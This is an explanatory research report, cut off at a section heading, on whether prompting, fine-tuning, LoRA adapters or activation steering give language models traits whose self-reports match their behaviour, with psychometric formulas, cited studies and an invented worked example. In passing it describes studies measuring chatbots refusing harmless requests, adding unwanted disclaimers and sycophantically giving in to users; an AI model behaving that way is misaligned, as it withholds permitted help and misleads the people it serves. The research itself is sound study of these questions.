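# Can fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation or activation steering give a language model behaviourally coherent traits?

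## Personas, traits and the ways of changing a model

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies train such models further so that they answer as an assistant, and a user can ask the assistant to answer as somebody else, such as a patient teacher, a cautious accountant or an agreeable colleague. Researchers in psychology and computer science have been testing whether a personality produced in this way affects more than how the model talks.

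In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompting a model to be agreeable changes its behaviour as well as its self-ratings. They gave twelve models, from small open ones up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a short description to adopt, such as a character who is agreeable, supportive and compassionate. The models then filled in a standard personality questionnaire. Separately, the researchers posed moral dilemmas that have no correct answer, recorded each model's yes or no, and posed the same dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite choice. More agreeable people tend to give in more to this kind of pressure. The models rated themselves as far more agreeable than before, but in the main result they gave in to the user no more often.

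Han and colleagues tested how well each score predicts whether the agreeable description was present. A self-rated agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that it was present by about 52 (a logistic coefficient of 3.95, with the other trait scores held equal). The same increase in giving in to the user multiplied the odds by 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03, which could easily be due to chance). The result depends somewhat on phrasing. Across three prompt styles, the coefficient for giving in ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The upper end was statistically significant, but still small compared with the 3.6 to 4.4 for self-ratings.

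All of this came from adding a sentence or two of text. Other ways of giving a model a personality change its weights or its internal activity, and they might succeed where the added text did not.

### How a chat model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model's context is all the text it receives at each step, including its own reply so far. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training has fixed, and they are all that two conversations with no shared text have in common.

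A language model represents each token position as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from its final value.

A conversation reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing whose turn it is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes three roles: system, user and assistant. The system prompt opens the conversation. The developer or operator usually writes it, and the user usually does not see it. It may give the date, set rules or assign a character; Lambert's example is a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. The model replies by continuing the sequence after the marker that opens the assistant's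 turn.

In this report, a persona is the character a model speaks and acts as, however that character came about. The pirate is a persona, and so is the default helpful assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the assistant as one character within a wider "persona space" and asks whether another character has taken its place in some odd conversations.

### Traits, questionnaires and behavioural tasks

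A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way that recurs across situations and differs between individuals. Most work on traits in language models uses the Big Five, the broad dimensions by which psychologists describe human personality. Openness covers creativity and interest in new ideas. Conscientiousness covers planning, persistence and impulse control. Extraversion covers sociability and positive mood, and agreeableness covers empathy and cooperation. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods.

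Researchers usually measure personality traits in people by asking them about themselves, and they use almost the same method for models. In Han and colleagues' version of the Big Five Inventory, the model is given one statement at a time and must reply with a single number, from 1 for "disagree strongly" to 5 for "agree strongly". The model's self-report for a trait is the score calculated from its answers to the statements about that trait.

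A behavioural task scores what the model chooses or does. Examples include the repeated moral dilemma and the Columbia Card Task, a measure of risk-taking that Han and colleagues adapted from psychology. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards. In simple terms, good cards add points, and a bad card subtracts points and ends the game. The model states how many cards it will turn over, and a higher number means more risk. The prompt does not mention personality.

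A model answers both kinds of test with a few characters of text, and in the card task it only states a choice in an imaginary game. But a score of 5 on "I am considerate" records a claim about conduct in general, while a changed answer to a dilemma is itself a small piece of conduct.

### Adding text to the context

The simplest intervention is the persona prompt. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, use a typical template that puts "You are" and a description before the question. Han and colleagues tried three framings, which gave the model a character to be, a description to match or an identity to adopt. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, put worked examples of all five traits into the prompt before asking for one of those traits.

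The weights do not change. The description affects later tokens only through the model's attention layers, which let each position draw on earlier ones, and it stops having any effect once it leaves the context.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights themselves. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts x together with responses y that show the wanted behaviour. An optimiser then adjusts the weights in many small steps to raise

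log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …,

the log-probability of each response token given the prompt and the response so far. As Lambert explains, this is the objective of the original training again, except that developers leave the prompt tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write replies and not to imitate users.

To train a model for agreeableness, one would use an agreeable speaker's replies to many kinds of questions. The training objective measures only how probable the model makes those replies, not how agreeable it is, so the model could learn either a general disposition or a stock of warm phrases.

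Preference training works from comparisons: for each prompt the data hold a chosen reply and a rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a widely used method, DPO, that learns from such pairs without reinforcement learning. For a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ it minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains more probability than the rejected one, each measured against the frozen copy.

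The training objective depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. Lambert points out that in practice both probabilities can drop, as long as the rejected reply's drops further, and that the freed probability then goes to replies that appear in neither half of the data. A model trained to prefer warm replies over cold ones may therefore learn to avoid cold replies more firmly than it learns to give warm ones.

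Full fine-tuning leaves the developer with a complete second copy of the model for every personality. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each original weight matrix W frozen and train a small correction beside it, so that the layer uses

W + (α/r)BA.

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The rank r is a small number, and α is a constant that sets the scale. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.

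Low-rank adaptation stores far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, adapted at rank 8. W holds 16,777,216 numbers, while B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapters plus the shared base take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

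LoRA makes it practical to train many variants of one base model and compare them much as a psychologist compares people. Handa and colleagues, for example, trained a separate rank-64 adapter for each trait. LoRA determines only the form of the weight change, so the training objective can come from either supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

### Changing the activations

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and intervenes in the residual stream while the model runs. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activation vector h by

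h + cv,

where v is a fixed direction, the steering vector, and c is a number that sets the strength. A negative c pushes the other way.

According to *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), the existing methods differ mainly in how they define v. The early version in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) ran the model on a single pair of prompts, one for a property such as love and one for its opposite, and subtracted one activation vector from the other. The usual choice since then is a difference of means:

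v = (average h on trait-high text) − (average h on trait-low text).

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) show in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* why averaging over well-matched pairs helps. They made two copies of each two-option question about a behaviour, identical except for the answer letter at the end. Subtracting one copy's activations at that letter from the other's cancels most of what the copies share, such as topic and wording, and averaging the differences over many questions cancels much of the remaining noise.

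Bas and Novak's method suits open-ended traits better. They wrote five prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and combined each with twenty questions. They then took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the fifteenth layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The persona vector method, covered in a later section, automates this by having another model write the contrasting prompts from a description of the trait.

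### Why steering sits between training and inference

Steering is usually described as an inference-time method, meaning that it is applied while a finished model runs. Bas and Novak stress that it needs no weight updates or retraining, and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also class it as an inference-time method in *Why Steering Works*. Yet discussions of model personality often group steering with fine-tuning and LoRA, as a way of changing the model instead of instructing it. This grouping has a mathematical basis, but it is misleading in one respect, since steering in its usual form trains no weights.

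Most of the computation in a layer consists of steps of the form Wx + bias, where x is the input and the bias is a fixed list of numbers added every time. Adding cv to the output gives

Wx + bias + cv = Wx + (bias + cv).

If c and v are the same at every token, the steered model is the same function as a model with an edited bias. An engineer could write the new bias into the model's file and delete the steering code. The model would then be permanently altered, but its output would be the same as the steered model's.

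The equivalence depends on which token positions the vector is added to and where in the model the bias sits. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector only at positions after the user's prompt, so the model processes the prompt unsteered, whereas an edited bias would also change that processing. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias inside a layer passes through further, possibly non-linear, steps before it reaches the residual stream. Training such a bias is therefore a different problem from training a vector that is added to the stream directly.

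LoRA turns out to be a near relative. With rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, and apart from the scale factor the adapter adds

b(a·x)

to the layer's output. The product a·x is one number. The adapter thus pushes in a fixed direction b, as steering does, but by an amount that depends on the input. A rank-eight adapter adds eight such terms. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, accordingly treat LoRA as a kind of adaptive steering. They also train steering vectors directly, one per layer, by reinforcement learning with every original weight frozen. Such a vector acts like ordinary steering but comes out of training, so "steering" alone does not tell a reader whether any training took place.

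For a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the options compare as follows.

| Intervention | What it adds to the layer's output | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole layer | ΔW x + Δbias | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | (α/8)BA x | 65,536 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | α b(a·x) | 8,192 |
| Steering vector | cv | 4,096 |

A constant steering vector adds the same change to a model's activations whether the model is answering a questionnaire item, a moral dilemma or a request for computer code. The final effect still varies, because later layers combine that change with the rest of the context. An adapter can learn to change activations strongly on text that resembles its training data and barely at all elsewhere. It could in principle make a model describe itself as agreeable without changing its other behaviour. It could also adjust how the model expresses a trait to suit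 the situation, as people do.

### The question

The question is whether fine-tuning, adapters or steering can produce coherent traits, meaning that the model's self-reports match its behaviour on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and continue to match over time. The individual under test may be a whole model, or one base model combined with a particular adapter, steering setting or persona prompt, so ten adapters on one base model count as ten individuals.

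There is a reasonable case for expecting these methods to work better than prompts. A persona prompt describes character, so it is obviously relevant to a questionnaire about character but not obviously relevant to a card game. Changed weights or a constant steering vector affect the model at every token, whatever the subject. Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's internal representations may be necessary for traits to affect its behaviour.

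Trait datasets consist largely of someone talking in an agreeable or cautious way, and the activations behind a steering vector often come from similar text. Training or steering a model with this material may therefore change how it talks without changing how it acts. This could be true even of a permanent change, since a model could describe itself as cautious in every conversation and still take large risks in each one.

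The answer matters to anyone who uses models to stand in for people in mock surveys, economic games or simulated communities. If assigned traits change only how a model describes itself, a model simulating an agreeable person will answer a survey convincingly but bargain like the default assistant. The answer also matters for predicting what a deployed model will do. Questionnaires take less time and money than observing a model at work, but they help predict its behaviour only if the answers track that behaviour.

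Developers have the most direct stake because they already shape character on purpose. Lambert calls the part of later training that shapes a model's personality and values "character training", and cites Claude 3, which Anthropic aimed to make curious, open-minded and thoughtful. A company that trains an assistant to be careful needs to know whether it will be careful when it can delete files, as well as when someone asks it about carefulness. Lambert writes in the November 2026 edition of the textbook that the field does not yet know the main trade-offs of character training or exactly how to study it.

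## What would count as coherence within one model

Researchers who call a model's personality "consistent" may mean any of five things: the model gives the same answers each time it takes a questionnaire, behaves as those answers suggest, behaves similarly across tasks, keeps its character through a long conversation, or differs from other models in a lasting way. Having one of these properties does not guarantee any of the others. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier result by Han and colleagues as an example, because the models had orderly personality profiles that did not predict their choices.

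Most of the measures are versions of the Pearson correlation. For individuals with scores x and y on two tests, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is positive when individuals who score above average on one test tend to score above average on the other. A within-model correlation compares adapters, personas or other conditions of one base model. A between-model correlation compares different models.

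### Stability under repetition and rewording

To check stability, researchers can give a test twice and correlate the two sets of scores across individuals (test-retest). They can also split one long set of answers at random into halves and correlate those (split-half). Each half holds only half the data, so its score is noisier than the full score, and the usual correction is

reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

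Halves that correlate at .60 imply a reliability of .75 for the whole test.

Models answer consistently when the wording stays the same. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits that chatbots have and people mostly do not, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations, and scores correlated at .965 or more from run to run. Some items were direct statements, and others were short scenarios with four options. The models' ranking on the statements was essentially unrelated to their ranking on scenarios about the same tendencies (mean r = −.07).

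*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found a similar weakness with questionnaires designed for humans. Changing how the questions were asked barely affected people's scores but generally had a larger effect on the scores of four models. High test-retest reliability may therefore show only that a model responds consistently to one wording.

### Agreement between self-report and behaviour

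Here x is a self-report score and y is a score on a behavioural task. Kocielnik and colleagues calculate r separately for each model, over about 54 observations that differ in random seed, sampling randomness and system prompt. To combine models they convert each r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

average the z values with weights of n − 3, where n is the number of observations, and convert the result back. The conversion, known as Fisher's z, evens out the uncertainty of correlations of different sizes.

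Contreras measured the between-model version. The 25 models wrote 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same five traits that the questionnaire covers. The average correlation between self-report and human rating was .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. For guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, the correlation was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below the average model on self-reported guardedness, but the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

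Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. Statisticians correct for this by dividing r by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. After that correction, the correlations for four of the five traits in Contreras's data still lie between −.18 and .26. The correlation for verbosity rises from .40 to .71, but the interval around the uncorrected figure includes zero. Noisy ratings do not explain the gap for guardedness, because the raters measured it more reliably than any other trait.

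### Consistency of behaviour across tasks

A researcher can leave self-report out altogether and ask whether individuals who are cautious in one task are also cautious in another. The measure is the average correlation over all pairs of tasks a and b:

cross-task consistency = average of r(yₐ, y_b).

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of three filters on records of agents at work, with a minimum of .30.

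It is difficult to choose tasks that express the same trait. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) draws on the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that different acts can serve one disposition. Agreeableness, for example, may appear as reassurance in one situation and as compromise in another. The same act can also have different meanings in different settings. A low correlation across tasks can therefore mean either that there is no trait or that the researcher picked tasks that don't express the same one. Researchers have to choose the tasks before they see the results, because anyone who searches enough tasks afterwards will find two that correlate.

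### Persistence

Persistence concerns one individual over time. A simple measure of drift at turn t of a conversation is

d = (average score at turn t − average score at turn 1) / standard deviation.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, used a measure of this form to compare self-reports before and after the prompt described a life event such as divorce or job loss. They also placed models in imagined locations. In several of these, the conscientiousness score of AutoGen, an agent framework they ran on GPT-4o-mini, fell by nearly 20 points out of a maximum of 60. The same formula works for behaviour, and for scores taken before and after a user presses the model to drop its persona.

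Average drift can be zero even when half the adapters grow more cautious and half grow less cautious. Correlating early and late scores across adapters would reveal this. Stability also needs to be checked separately for self-reports and behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questionnaire and the behavioural test into separate conversations, models' self-reports about deferring to others kept much of their earlier pattern (r = .59), but their actual deferring kept none of its earlier pattern (r = −.02).

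### Differentiation

A trait distinguishes individuals, so the differences between them have to be large enough to notice. The intraclass correlation measures this as a share of variance:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

The numerator is the variance between individuals, and σ²_within is the variance among one individual's own observations. With k observations for each individual, the usual estimate is

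ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) MSW),

where MSB is k times the variance of the individuals' averages and MSW is the average variance within individuals. To find out whether individuals keep their rank order from task to task, a researcher can put all tasks on a common scale and treat each task as one observation. The ICC is then high only if the same individuals come out high throughout.

Cross-task correlation can be high even when the differences between models are too small to notice. For example, ten adapters might differ by half a card in a card game, while each adapter's own choices vary by eight cards from round to round. Averaged over thousands of rounds, the adapters could rank in the same order in two games, giving a cross-task correlation near 1. But the ICC for single rounds would be close to zero, and users could not tell the adapters apart. Zhao and colleagues require an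 ICC of at least .10, so that at least a tenth of the variation in a behaviour lies between models.

### Why a shift in the average is not coherence

A study of a single fine-tuned model can usually report only that its questionnaire and task scores both rose, which is a result about averages. If training adds the same amount to every individual's x, x̄ rises by that amount too, so every difference xᵢ − x̄ stays the same and r does not change. Training can therefore raise both scores in every adapter while leaving them uncorrelated across adapters.

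McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) use an old example to make a related point about human experiments. Francis Galton calculated that a crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox was 1,197 pounds, which was exactly right. Individual guesses ranged from below 1,000 pounds to above 1,400, and only one person guessed 1,197, so the average described the crowd as a whole but almost none of its members.

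A single fine-tuned model gives one self-report score and one behaviour score. If both scores for caution, for example, rise after training, the model may have acquired a general disposition that affects both, or it may have separately learned cautious self-descriptions and cautious choices from the training data. Researchers can't calculate a correlation between the two scores from one model, so a test needs a population of individuals, and how they create that population affects what the correlation means.

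Varying the strength of the intervention is the easiest method. Zhang and colleagues, for example, steer one model at seven strengths from −1 to 1. But two separate effects of the same steering vector would both grow with its strength, and so would correlate strongly with each other. A correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour across strengths therefore shows that the answers track steering strength, but not that a single disposition links them to the behaviour.

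Training several adapters on the same data with different random seeds removes the dose as a shared cause, but the adapters may then differ so little that correlations across them are mostly noise. Training each adapter on a different speaker's data gives larger differences.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Three base models, P, Q and R, each have four adapters. A researcher records each adapter's self-rated caution, the number of cards it leaves face down in a card game, and how often it prompts the user for confirmation before running a risky command.

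| Adapter | Self-rated caution (1–5) | Cards left face down (of 32) | Risky commands checked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.5 | 7 | 35 |
| P2 | 1.5 | 13 | 25 |
| P3 | 2.5 | 7 | 25 |
| P4 | 2.5 | 13 | 35 |
| Q1 | 2.5 | 16 | 45 |
| Q2 | 2.5 | 22 | 35 |
| Q3 | 3.5 | 16 | 35 |
| Q4 | 3.5 | 22 | 45 |
| R1 | 3.5 | 19 | 70 |
| R2 | 3.5 | 25 | 60 |
| R3 | 4.5 | 19 | 60 |
| R4 | 4.5 | 25 | 70 |

P, Q and R average 2, 3 and 4 on self-rated caution, and 10, 19 and 22 on cards left face down. The between-model correlation across these three pairs is .96. Self-rated caution also correlates with checking commands at .97, and the two behavioural tasks correlate with each other at .87.

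The relation disappears within any one base model. The self-ratings of Q's four adapters differ from their average by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and their numbers of cards differ from their average by −3, 3, −3 and 3. Multiplying each adapter's two differences gives 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 1.5, which sum to zero. The sum is also zero for P and R, and for every other pair of columns.

A pooled analysis of all twelve adapters hides this. The numerator of r splits into two parts:

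Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = Σ n_m(x̄_m − x̄)(ȳ_m − ȳ) + Σ(x − x̄_m)(y − ȳ_m).

Here x̄_m and ȳ_m are the averages for base model m, and n_m is its number of adapters. The overall averages are 3 and 17, so the between-model part is 4 × [(−1)(−7) + (0)(2) + (1)(5)] = 48. The within-model part is 0, so the pooled correlation of 48/√(11 × 420) = .71 comes entirely from differences between base models.

Kocielnik and colleagues use a regression that keeps the two parts separate, known as a Mundlak decomposition:

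y = β₀ + β_within(x − x̄_m) + β_between x̄_m + error.

In the invented data, β_between is 6, meaning that models leave six more cards face down for each extra point of self-rated caution, and β_within is 0. The questionnaire could therefore help a company choose between P, Q and R, but not help a developer choose among Q's four adapters. If the unadapted Q had rated itself at 2.0 and left 12 cards face down, all four adapters would have raised both scores, and a report of average effects would make the adaptation look successful.

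The ICC for self-rated caution is .73 when base models are treated as the individuals. The questionnaire therefore distinguishes well between base models, although it predicts nothing about the adapters of any single base model.

Kocielnik and colleagues found a real pattern of this kind in eleven models. Across eight pairings of a Big Five trait with a behavioural task, the within-model slopes on standardised scores were between 0.00 and 0.05 in size. Between models, higher self-reported neuroticism went with less risk-taking in the card task, with a slope of 0.63 in the expected direction. However, eleven models is a small sample, and the only other significant between-model slope, for openness and implicit bias, was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The within-model result is also limited because the conditions varied only the sampling settings and the system prompt, which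 may have changed personality too little for a questionnaire to detect.

### The human yardstick

People are not very consistent by these standards either. Since a 1928 study of conscientiousness in schoolchildren, researchers had assumed that people's rank order on a trait stays stable from one situation to the next. Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and concluded that this assumption was untenable and that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places. Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour at no more than about .20, and Zhao and colleagues put the ceiling at about .30. At r = .20, the trait score accounts for 4% of the variance in the behaviour.

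Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are poor measures. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, a journal article on the same dispute, Epstein showed for several kinds of response that reliability rises as one averages over more occasions. Rushton (1983) calls this the principle of aggregation, by which measurement errors cancel when a researcher combines many examples.

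The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose any two occasions correlate at r. On a standardised scale, each occasion then consists of a lasting tendency with variance r and passing influences with variance 1 − r. Averaging k occasions leaves the first variance alone and divides the second by k. The share of the average's variance that comes from the lasting tendency is therefore

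r_k = r / [r + (1 − r)/k] = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With k = 2, this is the split-half correction. If single occasions correlate at .20, averages of five occasions correlate at .56, averages of ten at .71 and averages of twenty at .83.

Aggregation also raises a questionnaire's correlation with behaviour. If a questionnaire correlates at .20 with each single act, and the acts correlate at .20 with each other, it would correlate at .20/√(.20 + .80/20) = .41 with the average of twenty acts. But it would still predict any one act as badly as before, so a developer who worries about a single deletion of files still faces Mischel's problem. Aggregating a hundred rounds of one card game measures caution in that game very precisely but provides no evidence about caution elsewhere.

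More specific questions predict behaviour better. The Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological account of deliberate action, uses questions about what a person intends to do in a particular setting. In people, these intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47, according to the meta-analysis that Kocielnik and colleagues use as a benchmark when testing the approach on models.

These figures should be applied to models with care. Repeating a test is easy with a model, so studies often average over many runs, and those averaged scores should be compared with the aggregated human figure, not with .20. The human correlations also come from comparing different people, whereas 54 runs of one model with different seeds and system prompts resemble one person on many occasions at least as much as they resemble 54 people. If a broad questionnaire predicted every single task at .90, the model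 would be far more coherent than any human population, and it would be sensible to suspect first that the tasks just reworded the questionnaire.

### Whether human measures apply to models

The benchmarks assume that a questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Psychologists call this assumption measurement invariance and test it whenever they carry a questionnaire from one population to another. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set it out with a simple model of how an answer comes about:

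Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Xᵢ is the answer to item i, ξ is the underlying trait, αᵢ is the item's baseline, λᵢ is the strength of the link between trait and answer, and εᵢ is noise. The test is invariant for a group g if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of answers. In words, two individuals with the same level of the trait should have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

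Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave personality tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. After reverse-scoring the opposite items, the average difference between the two kinds of item on the five-point scale was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, compared with close to zero in people.

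The team then gave each model 100 personas and a Big Five questionnaire. When people answer such a questionnaire, the items fall into five clear groups, one for each trait. None of the three models reproduced that structure. Yet Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal reliability, was acceptable for all three (.70 to .94), so a researcher who checked only alpha would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

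The human data also fell short of the conventional standard in the simplest statistical model, where GPT-4 did about as well. A fuller statistical model, with finer sub-traits and a general tendency to agree, fitted the human answers well or nearly so, but the calculation did not reach a solution for the language models. All three language models date from 2023, so the result is a reason to test newer ones but does not settle how they would do.

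The 2025 paper also explains why human-looking averages are weak evidence. Average human scores lie near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. A program that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on ordinary items and 6 − 4 = 2 on reversed ones. If half the items are reversed, its average is 3, which is within that human range.

Invariance can also fail between two fine-tuned versions of one model. Sühr and colleagues point out that training a model on legal questions would raise its score on a general knowledge test without making it more intelligent. The same could happen with personality. An adapter that makes a model more likely to agree with flattering statements raises αᵢ for those items, so the questionnaire score rises while ξ stays the same.

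A study has to define what counts as an individual before it calculates anything, because it isn't obvious what the population is. GPT-4 might be one individual whose answers vary, or a population from which each persona prompt draws a member. Whether the spread of answers is noise or personality depends on which interpretation the study adopts.

One response is to stop using traits defined for humans. Contreras's questionnaire does this, but self-report still barely tracked behaviour, so human vocabulary cannot fully explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues also drop the questionnaire and derive traits from what agents did and wrote in recorded tasks, which avoids the problem of models agreeing with every item.

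Behavioural scores still need interpretation. A model may turn over too many cards because it is reckless or because it has miscalculated the odds, and the number of cards alone is not enough to tell which. A claim about caution therefore needs evidence from other tasks in which recklessness and bad arithmetic would lead to different choices.

Comparing adapters of one base model with each other requires weaker assumptions than comparing models with people. A self-rating of 4 need not mean what it means for a person, as long as adapters that rate themselves as more cautious also act more cautiously. Correlating self-ratings with behaviour on tasks outside the training data can test directly whether the ratings predict behaviour. If the correlation is near zero, however, invariance matters again, because the adapters may lack a common disposition or the questionnaire may be measuring something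 else.

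## Experiments on prompted personas

Most experiments that compare a model's self-description with its behaviour have used personas that exist only as text in the prompt. Their results are the baseline that fine-tuning, adapters or steering would have to beat. Some prompts have changed models' decisions a good deal, so this baseline is higher than the near-zero effect of Han and colleagues' agreeableness prompt suggests.

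### Self-ratings and choices without a persona

Before assigning any persona, Han and colleagues tested whether a model's default answers to personality questionnaires predict its behaviour. They gave twelve chat models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. They ran every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three ordinary system prompts and three sampling temperatures (which control how randomly the software picks tokens).

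The models also did tasks adapted from psychology. A card game measured risk-taking, and repeated moral dilemmas measured sycophancy, meaning giving in to a user's opinion. To test implicit bias, each model matched names typical of two social groups to good or bad words, and was scored on how lopsided its matches were. To test honesty, the models answered factual questions, half of which included invented names or things, and rated their confidence twice. One score measured how well the first rating matched the model's accuracy, and another measured how closely the two ratings agreed.

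Research on people predicts the direction of most links between a trait and a task. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of the links were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce roughly 5%, so some of them are probably real. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the predicted direction, close to the 50% expected by chance.

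The largest models did somewhat better. When all links were counted, significant or not, their direction matched the human pattern in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance. Since this was only one model out of twelve, it is hard to say whether its size or something particular to its training made the difference.

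These runs varied only the sampling and some bland system prompts. Persona prompts are a stronger test because they change self-ratings substantially.

### Two trait prompts

In the study's final experiment, Han and colleagues paired the agreeable persona with the moral dilemmas, and a self-regulated persona with the card game. The two pairings gave similar results. In the second, self-rated self-regulation predicted whether the persona was present, with coefficients between 2.2 and 2.9 across three prompt styles, but the number of cards turned over did not, with coefficients between −0.14 and 0.20, none of them significant.

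The self-regulated persona also distorted the rest of the personality profile. It raised self-rated conscientiousness even more than self-regulation, and it lowered self-rated agreeableness and openness. Among chat models without a persona, higher self-regulation had gone together with higher agreeableness and openness, so the persona's self-description did not match the usual profile of a self-regulated model.

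Han and colleagues (ICML, a machine-learning conference, 2026) call the mismatch a "personality illusion". The term is broader than their evidence, because they tested personas on only two behaviours, chosen for having shown the most counterintuitive patterns in the earlier experiment. Failures in these two least promising cases show that a persona can change self-ratings without changing behaviour, but they don't show how often this happens.

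### A questionnaire about the task itself

In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, offered a different explanation. They argue that the Big Five were the wrong instrument, since broad traits predict single behaviours poorly even in people. They instead used questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which intention leads to action. A person's intention to do something depends on whether they think it is a good idea (attitude), whether they think others expect it of them (subjective norm), and whether they feel able to do it (perceived behavioural control).

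On a Big Five item, the model might rate whether it is someone who is cautious. On the matching new item, it rates whether it intends to turn over cards carefully when making risky decisions in this card game.

The researchers tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. They wrote two versions of each questionnaire, based on contrasting policies. For sycophancy, the model rated its intention to judge independently in one version and its intention to defer when uncertain in the other. Neither the questionnaire nor the task included an instruction to be consistent.

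They also varied whether the questionnaire and the task came in the same conversation or in two separate ones. To produce variation within each model, they used either a grid of 27 combinations of sampling settings and system prompts, or 30 personas from a large collection of character descriptions. With two versions of the questionnaire, this gives 54 observations per model for the grid and 60 for the personas.

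The table shows average within-model correlations for the grid. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the one-conversation runs and its behaviour in the matching separate runs.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, one conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
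| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, the new questionnaires predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. The average correlation was .40 without the implicit-bias task and .25 with it. For Big Five scores, collected in the same way for the same tasks, it was at most .07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait, three showed a significant correlation, two of them in the opposite direction to the one expected.

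Oddly, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes made more stereotyped matches in the implicit-bias test. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. An auditor who knew about the reversal could use it to predict a model's behaviour. But if coherence means that a model acts as it says it will, a negative correlation is a failure of coherence, however reliable it is.

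### Priming and common causes

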